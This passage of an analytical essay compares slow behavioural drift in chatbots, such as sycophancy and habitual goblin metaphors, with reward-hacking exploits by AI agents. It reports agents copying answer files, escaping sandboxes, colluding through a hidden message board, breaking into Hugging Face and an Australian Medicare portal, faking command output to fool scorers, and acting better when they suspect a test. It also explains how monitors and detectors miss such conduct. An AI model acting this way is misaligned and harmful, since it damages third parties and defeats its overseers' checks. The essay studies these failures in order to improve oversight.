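| Lasting shift, in standard deviations of the sample average | Shewhart | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 281 | 74.2 | 140 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 8.38 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
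| 3 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.57 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of 1 four to five times as fast as the Shewhart chart, but is slightly slower for a shift of 3. With h = 5, it also runs longer before a false alarm than the Shewhart chart does, an average of 465 samples according to JMP, a maker of statistical software.

An overseer could use the same charts for a chatbot. The average score of 2,500 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.02, so a drift of 0.02 counts as a shift of 1 in the table. If the overseer scores 2,500 outputs a day, the CUSUM chart detects the drift after 8 to 10 days on average, and the Shewhart chart after 44. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for deployed models, with alarms that lead to an audit, human review or suspending a feature. Xie notes that users and their questions also change over time.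 A fixed set of test questions can help an overseer tell such changes from drift in the model.

Neither chart works well if the target moves. NIST warns that "changing the control limits frequently would negate any usefulness" of a chart. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates the problem in simulations of AI agents that learn from one another. With limits based on the latest 200 steps, the chart caught an agent that turned bad over 10 steps but mostly missed one that took 800, because the limits shifted with it. A CUSUM chart with a moving target has the same weakness.

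Fixed limits caused the opposite problem, because they repeatedly raised alarms when the agents learned things they were supposed to learn. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can avoid this trade-off completely. A chatbot developer faces a milder version, since releases are occasional and people can review each alarm. But if reviewers accept a warmer tone as intended and reset the target to match the new release, the target will also include any flattery in that release.

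An overseer also has to set a fixed target before the drift begins. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a decline in long conversations that began with the first turn, before a monitor could establish a baseline. Even in control conversations without that early decline, where the only drift was scheduled, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one other model and 1 of 18 with another, within 33 turns. The handbook's average detection times assume that the overseer knows the normal level and spread, and a rule set for one model may not suit another.

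### Which failure takes more checking

The two sample sizes aren't quite comparable yet, because one gives a 95% chance of success and the other 80%. Raising the second to 95% changes 15.7/δ² to about 26/δ². A drift then takes as many outputs from each version as an exploit takes in total when

p ≈ 0.115 δ²

| Size of the drift | Outputs from each version | Exploit that takes as many |
|---|---|---|
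| 0.1 | 2,600 | 1 in 870 |
| 0.02 | 65,000 | 1 in 22,000 |

Any exploit rarer than the one in the last column takes more outputs to find than the drift in the same row. An exploit that appears in one in a million outputs takes 46 times as many to find as even the smaller drift. If the developer has no scores for the old version and has to collect them too, the drift's total doubles, which doesn't change the comparison much.

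Drift is usually easier to find than an exploit when somebody measures the trait fairly against a fixed baseline, unless the drift is tiny or the exploit is common. Drift escapes notice when nobody scores the trait, the rater likes the change, or each release becomes the standard for the next. Collecting more outputs solves only the last of these problems, and inefficiently. To detect each step of 0.02 separately, the developer would need 39,000 outputs from every version, 25 times as many as it would need to detect the total drift by the fifth release by comparing that release with the original.

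## How two broad drifts in ChatGPT were found and corrected

All three of these problems arose with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, users who tried the update liked it, and the earlier version that the company restored was also too flattering. A year later, OpenAI described a second drift, in which its models kept using goblins in their metaphors. OpenAI's accounts of the two cases include training details that no outsider could have supplied, but they are the company's version of events. Reporters have filled in some of what the first account left out.

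### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, developers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

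Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward subtracts one point from an answer for flattery, and each of three new signals adds 0.4 points for it. With any one of the new signals, flattery still has a net penalty of 0.6 points, but with all three it has a net reward of 0.2, so training starts to encourage it.

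The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares how they respond. Staff called the winning candidate HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

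The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was less happy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its members said that HH felt off because it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going, and they opened a Slack channel to discuss it. In OpenAI's own, milder account, hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some did say that the model "felt" slightly off.

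None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, so nobody could check that impression against a measurement. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few experts. It decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

People who read the answers closely had noticed this drift before launch, without a test or a spectacular example. That counts against the idea that drift is invisible in single conversations. But their impression was not enough to stop the launch when all the metrics supported it.

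OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

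The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI corrected the problem before it knew the cause. A developer who has kept the previous version can restore it without knowing what went wrong with the new one.

The changes in process took longer to describe than the rollback took to carry out. OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
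- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Most of these measures would help only with a drift that someone has already identified or at least sensed.

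### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, as the default for hundreds of millions of people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

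Signs of trouble appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but a less validating default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

The smaller drift therefore lasted more than four months after GG's release, while the larger one lasted five days. Both affected the same trait, at the same company, in the same spring. OpenAI knew about GG's flattery by the end of April and kept the model for its other strengths, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But it shows that a mild drift can persist after detection if it comes with improvements the developer wants. An overseer can delete a single bad output without losing anything else, but rolling back a whole model also undoes whatever else has improved since.

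OpenAI's incentives hadn't changed much either. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and the company soon made it warmer. In a notice quoted by a user in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company promised small touches like "Good question" and said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". So OpenAI was now testing even a subtle change for flattery. The same user complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't appeared before, which may or may not count as flattery, depending on how the test defines it.

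In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

### Goblins

The second drift was much less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

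OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, which is understandable, since a single "little goblin" in an answer does no harm. The 175% rise made the word nearly three times as common, but if it had appeared in one answer in 10,000 before, it would still have appeared in fewer than three in 10,000 afterward.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase and a second investigation. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made these mentions about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. Most of what had looked like a broad drift was concentrated in this small part of the traffic, and the remainder was spread thinly across other responses.

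The concentration pointed to the training for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. Codex checked how each reward signal had scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins and answers that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by mentions of creatures would be expected to do so in around half.

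OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to metaphors with creatures. This also fits the covariance rule, since a rare word needs an unusually large advantage before training makes it common enough to notice.

That reward explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not the one-third that appeared elsewhere, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, both with and without the prompt. The rate without it started much lower, but both rose by nearly the same proportion. The model had learned a habit in one setting and carried it into the others.

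Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitating good answers. If the highly rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers may in turn be used to train its successor. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

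OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that had favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring Nerdy would by itself have cut goblin mentions by about two-thirds, assuming its users then saw as few as everyone else, but it did not change the model's own tendency to produce them.

GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppressed the habit but didn't train it out of the model. People found the instruction after the model's release in April, as Engadget's *ChatGPT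 developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* describes. OpenAI then published its explanation, along with a command users can run to remove the instruction.

### Days and months

| | GPT-4o update | Goblin metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| First noticed | Before launch, then again within two days of release | November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1 |
| Who noticed | Expert testers, then users | A safety researcher, during a check that users' complaints had prompted |
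| Cause found | A preliminary account about a week after the rollout began | After the release of GPT-5.4, about four months later |
| Corrected | Five days after the rollout began, by restoring an earlier version | Partly in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 still needed an instruction in April |

The more harmful drift was also corrected sooner. HH had become so flattering that a single reply was enough to make people laugh at it, and users posted those replies in public. It was a loud drift, in the terms used earlier, because its absurd answers made the problem obvious, as a glaring exploit is supposed to. Someone who thinks exploits are safer could fairly say that this case supports them, since the drift was caught when it started to produce outputs that looked like exploits. But it was still a broad shift in an ordinary trait, and OpenAI removed it within a week.

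ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a harder case for that view, because developers almost had a single line to delete. One reward, written for one personality, had started the habit, and anyone could measure it by counting how often one word appeared.

The second case also counts against the view that drift is safer, at least against its argument from retraining. Christiano's limit on total loss grows with the delay before retraining, so a delay of five months instead of five days raises it about thirtyfold. The delay was long partly because training runs overlap, so a developer who finds a fault in one model may already be building it into the next. Retraining also made the goblin habit worse for a while, because some of the new training data came from models that already had it. Nobody was harmed because the habit was harmless, but the same feedback loop could have reinforced a worse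 one.

The goblin case also gives some support to the third view, that each failure can turn into the other. A narrow error in a reward that applied to one setting became a broad habit in a commercial product. Most of the earlier evidence for this kind of spread came from small models or deliberately bad training. However, although the model put goblins in more kinds of answer, OpenAI reported no new kinds of misbehaviour.

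### A drift with neither advantage

A drift could be as mild as the early goblin drift but affect a trait that is hard to count, such as flattery. For example, a chatbot might become slightly more likely to take the user's side in a quarrel with a friend.

Users would be unlikely to complain. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people discuss decisions with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as flattering as people like. If so, users will object to a drift that goes well past that level, as HH did, but welcome one that moves towards it.

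The method that solved the goblin case would also be harder to apply to sycophancy. OpenAI could sort answers by whether they contained a word, but sorting them by whether they took the user's side too readily would require a judge, which would make mistakes and might be sycophantic itself. Someone would also have to think of checking for the trait. The November check included goblins because one researcher happened to have seen a few.

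Google's Gemini models provide something close to a measured example. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) wrote 350 prompts that invite flattery or false agreement and tried them on eight models from three generations. One of the eight, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, also scored each reply from 1 (neutral or corrective) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise). Without added instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

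The judge also gave each reply a simple verdict on whether the model had challenged the user. Those verdicts caught 96% of the replies that scored 4 or more, but only 6% of those that scored between 2 and 4. Because there were almost nine times as many of the milder replies, the verdicts caught only about 15% of all replies that scored 2 or more.

An update that turned one reply in ten from clean to moderately sycophantic would be a large change. But at Keough's detection rates, it would raise the share of replies that fail the pass-or-fail test by only about 0.6 percentage points, from 4.4% to 5.0%. Detecting that rise at the usual 80% power would take around 19,000 replies from each version, while comparing average scores would take a few hundred. A developer who faithfully ran a sycophancy test could therefore still miss the drift because the test graded replies only as pass or fail.

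Keough's exact figures deserve some caution because the judge was grading itself along with seven related models, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters, who saw mostly borderline replies. Adding a short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, so a drift like this may be easy to suppress once someone has measured it.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

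OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, improved on the sycophancy tests that the company had added. Its system card, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The essay is positive about these results but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice.

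*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots in long conversations, also found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though substantial amounts of both remained.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, each from a user leaning one way on a decision, to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They had another model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Every model gave more arguments for than against. Across these models, the average imbalance had fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, which is indistinguishable from no change.

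A Stanford study, however, found that sycophancy in language models had grown stronger, according to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Owen Queen and a colleague retested 50 well-known quirks, including sycophancy, on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Two other quirks had also grown stronger, while nearly half of the 50 had practically vanished, after 16 months on average.

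These results can all be right, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that don't change together. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, showed how much results depend on the wording of the test. He asked 106 models to approve everyday choices, such as a name for a cat, and allowed only yes or no. He asked about every option in each choice, so that a model's own preferences would cancel out.

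Older models tended to agree a little more when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when they asked neutrally. In five of six model families, newer models agreed less. A developer who tracked only that phrase would conclude that the problem was gone, and that models had even begun to resist users who sought approval.

But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than normal in the first case and 48 points more often in the second, though the user's preference was equally clear in both. Parikh can't tell whether the newer models had learned to react to particular wording, but he warns that a fixed test "will read as cured on models tuned against it". Yes-or-no answers about cats are also very different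 from the conversations that worried OpenAI.

Comparing every release with a fixed baseline can become less reliable if developers train against the baseline questions or the questions leak into the training data. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) therefore recommends using fresh scenarios alongside the fixed ones.

Averages can also obscure where flattery is common. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic described those two subjects as exceptions. As with the goblins, a developer would learn more by breaking the total down by setting than by tracking only the total.

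It isn't clear that user feedback is the main source of the sycophancy that remains. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in open models after each stage of training. Training on people's preferences added little or nothing on most of its measures. The tendency to validate users jumped earlier, in every model family, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Parikh's tests of open models partly conflict with this. In one of them, preference training raised agreement with a user's stated choice from 19 points above neutral to 42. OpenAI may well have been right about the thumbs-up signal in April 2025, but removing it would still leave any flattery a model had learned by imitation. Imitation is also how the goblin references spread from one model to the next.

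Outside researchers have trouble tracking such drift because companies can change a model without announcing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same programming interface twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. Companies' own reports don't always provide the missing information. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the August 2026 system card for new default models in ChatGPT, list tests for mental health, hallucinations and resistance to misuse, but none for sycophancy.

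## How exploits by AI agents were found, and whether the fixes held

An outsider who suspects that a chatbot has become more flattering can ask it questions to investigate. But the evidence of exploits by AI agents is mostly in long records of commands, files and written reasoning, which the developer holds and hardly anyone reads. The view that exploits are safer because people can see and patch them therefore depends on whether software can find them in those records.

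### Can software recognise an exploit?

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets into one benchmark of 92,761 rows. They then had six inexpensive language models estimate the probability that each of 5,021 task attempts was a hack. The two best models with complete results classified more than 93% of the attempts correctly. The model that ranked attempts best gave a randomly chosen exploit a higher probability than a randomly chosen honest attempt about 96.2% of the time.

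One of those two models wrongly flagged only 2.2% of honest attempts. If exploits were rare and the model caught nine in ten of them, most of its alarms would be false, as with the outlier filter described earlier, but a person would have about a fortieth as much to read.

The models did worse on the two sources that most resemble an agent's real work, which contain long records of agents using tools over many steps. On these, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and the share of exploits they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these sources differ from the others in several ways, including the kinds of exploit they contain.

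The same four models' accuracy varied widely with the kind of exploit. They were right 98 to 100% of the time about tampering with the code that computes the reward, but only 54 to 72% of the time about exploits of the surrounding environment, such as changing a time limit so that a failing test passes. The figures for environment exploits are based on at most 43 examples.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian built TRACE, one of the two harder sources, to test stronger models (*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, 2026). It has 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them without exploits. An AI agent wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the exploits subtle and gradual, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read records one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Both missed exploits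 and false alarms lower the score, so it isn't the share of exploits caught. Claude Opus 4.5, reading records one at a time, raised no false alarms but missed many exploits. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Comparison helped more when exploits were rare, with every model identifying them better as the share of honest records in a group rose from 25% to 90%. An exploit may therefore become harder to recognise once training has made it common. This resembles the problem of a moving baseline in drift, and developers could try the same remedy of keeping honest runs from an earlier version for comparison.

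Models also have more trouble understanding exploits that depend on meaning than those visible in the code's form. Deshpande and colleagues checked whether a model that had correctly flagged a record could also name the kind of exploit. Scores were roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical tricks, such as rewriting a test, and 0 to 0.4 for exploits that take some understanding of the task's purpose, such as flooding a program with comments to make it look thorough. The scores cover only records that a model had flagged, so they don't measure how many exploits models miss.

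Some detectors did not flag an exploit because the user in the record had accepted the work, or because the agent had been open about taking a shortcut. A monitor that relies on the user's acceptance will miss exploits that fooled the user.

Training a detector on known exploits doesn't reliably prepare it for new ones. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its ranking score improved on five of the six sources but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on School of Reward Hacks.

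### Making shortcuts harder to take

Once developers know about an exploit, they can often close it off. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and counted how often they took a shortcut even though an honest solution was available. In one run, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, but it came across a file that already listed the answers and copied them.

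Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. All 13 models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

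Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single measure cut the exploit rate by more than 42%, so most of the benefit came from combining them.

This is good evidence for the patching view, because the changes removed opportunities to cheat without making the models less useful. But Thaman tested the same finished models in both environments, and models trained in the hardened one might learn exploits that these models never tried. The rules for counting exploits might not cover those, so Thaman treats the reported rates as lower bounds. Thaman also expects diminishing returns from hardening as models improve.

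Models also cheated more when the work was harder. When Thaman made the honest solutions two to ten times as demanding and left the shortcuts unchanged, none of the 13 models cheated less. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, which could be chance on its own, since its original result was compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. But chance is unlikely to explain why all 13 models moved in the same direction. The result also fits the earlier calculation for pass-or-fail scores, in which cheats dominate when honest success is rare. A developer who measures exploits only on easy tasks will probably underestimate how often they happen on hard ones.

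In models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as sensible efficiency. A monitor that relied on these rationales would miss the other 28%. In a separate test by Quan and colleagues, a detector's ranking score fell from 0.977 on whole records to 0.645 on the reasoning alone (guessing would score 0.5).

### Changing the model

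Developers can also train a model not to take shortcuts. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less inclined than its predecessors to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026).

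Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the newer model's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, so some of the fall may reflect good behaviour under observation. Even if the whole fall is real, 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. The figure also covers more than reward exploits, because an agent can misuse a credential when no score is at stake.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

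The most serious known case of agents going outside their sandbox to improve a score happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its products. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

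METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had instead communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards.

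Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce a passing answer for any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed with the cheat they already had.

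The break-in was more a search for a reward exploit than an exploit itself, and it produced no general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. But the habits behind it had been rewarded earlier, during training. OpenAI found that an agent had gained access to a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a positive reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, and so did probing of the surrounding infrastructure. This fits the view that exploits can spread to other behaviour, although OpenAI reviewed the training only in retrospect and can't tell how much each reward contributed.

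### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Three more warnings followed.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | Staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
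| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared server | Took the server offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged further unusual activity | Stopped the test and, a day later, connected it to Hugging Face |

The early July repairs held for about a day. On July 8, agents found another way to exchange messages and used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. As with the narrow patches described earlier, OpenAI had blocked one route but left the reason to cheat in place, because the persistent model still faced impossible tasks.

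Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack on July 16, before anyone knew where it came from. Hugging Face had detected and analysed the attack largely with AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open model on its own machines.

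OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned its own infrastructure. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. This discovery came 23 days after the first June alert, whereas the flattering GPT-4o update, an example of drift, had lasted five days.

Yet the agents' behaviour was blatant. They wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and deceiving the scorer. After the incident, OpenAI tested the automatic reviewer it offers to customers on records of the attack. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A single record would have been enough to prove that something was badly wrong, which is an assumption behind the case for exploits. But OpenAI had not used the reviewer during the test, and when people saw part of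 the behaviour in June, they misjudged how serious it was.

Transcripts may also become less trustworthy. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked the output of a command. All the cases it saw were small, obvious trials, and they almost always targeted the automatic scorer, not people. But METR couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated fakes. If agents get better at faking output, they could hide exploits that would be obvious in an accurate transcript.

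### Damage and response

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that handle datasets on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also gained control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, some of which the company had to rebuild.

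The damage could have been much worse, given how much access the agents had. Christiano's argument from retraining applies only in low-stakes situations, which excludes an agent with administrator access to another company's servers.

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the test from running. On July 25, it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also plans stronger isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to training. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model was given the instructions and software that OpenAI's commercial coding agent uses. This is encouraging, but the experiments were done after the fact and tested a known kind of attack.

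OpenAI therefore had to discard a whole model to remove this failure, along with any useful abilities the model had. Patching an exploit is easy when the fault is one line in a scoring script, but much harder when training has turned cheating into a general habit.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The warnings in May and June are relevant to that claim, although they are easier to interpret in hindsight.

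OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover unobserved hacks, and the company's own review after the break-in found new ones. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. This is close to Christiano's worry about missing medium-sized warnings.

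### Incidents that took months to come to light

Hugging Face spotted the intruders quickly because it was watching its own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long an incident can go unnoticed when the evidence is in a developer's archive. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and on July 30 disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of records, and in August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January.

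Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is about one case in 120 million records, so an overseer reading records at random would need to read about 360 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching specifically for internet access made the task manageable, but Anthropic could do this only after it knew what to look for.

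These four cases may not have been reward exploits. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Attacking a real system in the belief that it is a practice target is a dangerous mistake, but it is different from exploiting a flawed score. Still, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

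In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government didn't hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay of about three months includes the time taken both to discover the breach and to tell the government, so it doesn't measure only how hard the breach was to detect. The difference hardly matters to the government, which couldn't check its systems or warn anyone until it knew. By contrast, Hugging Face had already found the agents in its systems when OpenAI contacted it, nine days after they first got in.

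The breach alone doesn't establish that the Medicare case was a reward exploit. It would be one if the agent had entered the portal to get a score it hadn't earned, or if a flawed reward had taught it to ignore limits on access. But the agent might have entered only because its task called for the data. So the case is evidence that serious misbehaviour by agents can go unnoticed for months, but weaker evidence that reward exploits can.

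### Which exploits people can see and patch

Mechanical exploits in a closed environment, such as rewriting a test or copying an answer file, best fit the optimistic view. Simple software recognises many of them, a developer who controls the environment can remove most of the opportunities, and little harm follows if a few get through. The boat in the lagoon and most of the shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark are examples.

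The picture fits less well when recognising the exploit requires understanding what the task was for, or when the evidence is scattered through a long record. It fits worst when an agent can act on the outside world and keeps trying because it can't succeed honestly. Anyone who reads the right record may catch such an agent easily, but it can do damage before then, and fixing one exploit doesn't remove its reason to look for another.

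## How much harm small shifts do when they add up

After the July break-in, Hugging Face could list what the agents had taken. Nobody can make such a list for a chatbot that has become slightly more flattering, because no single conversation does much damage. Researchers have to estimate the harm by measuring a small effect in a sample of people and multiplying it by the number of users. This can greatly overstate the harm, because small errors may cancel out or wear off before the next ones arrive.

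### Errors that cancel and errors that add

Suppose people ask a chatbot to estimate some quantity, and its errors are independent, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the errors cancel, so the total of n errors is typically about √n in size. Suppose training also raises every estimate by 0.02, the smaller of the two drifts in the earlier sample-size calculations. These shifts are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and they add 0.02n to the total.

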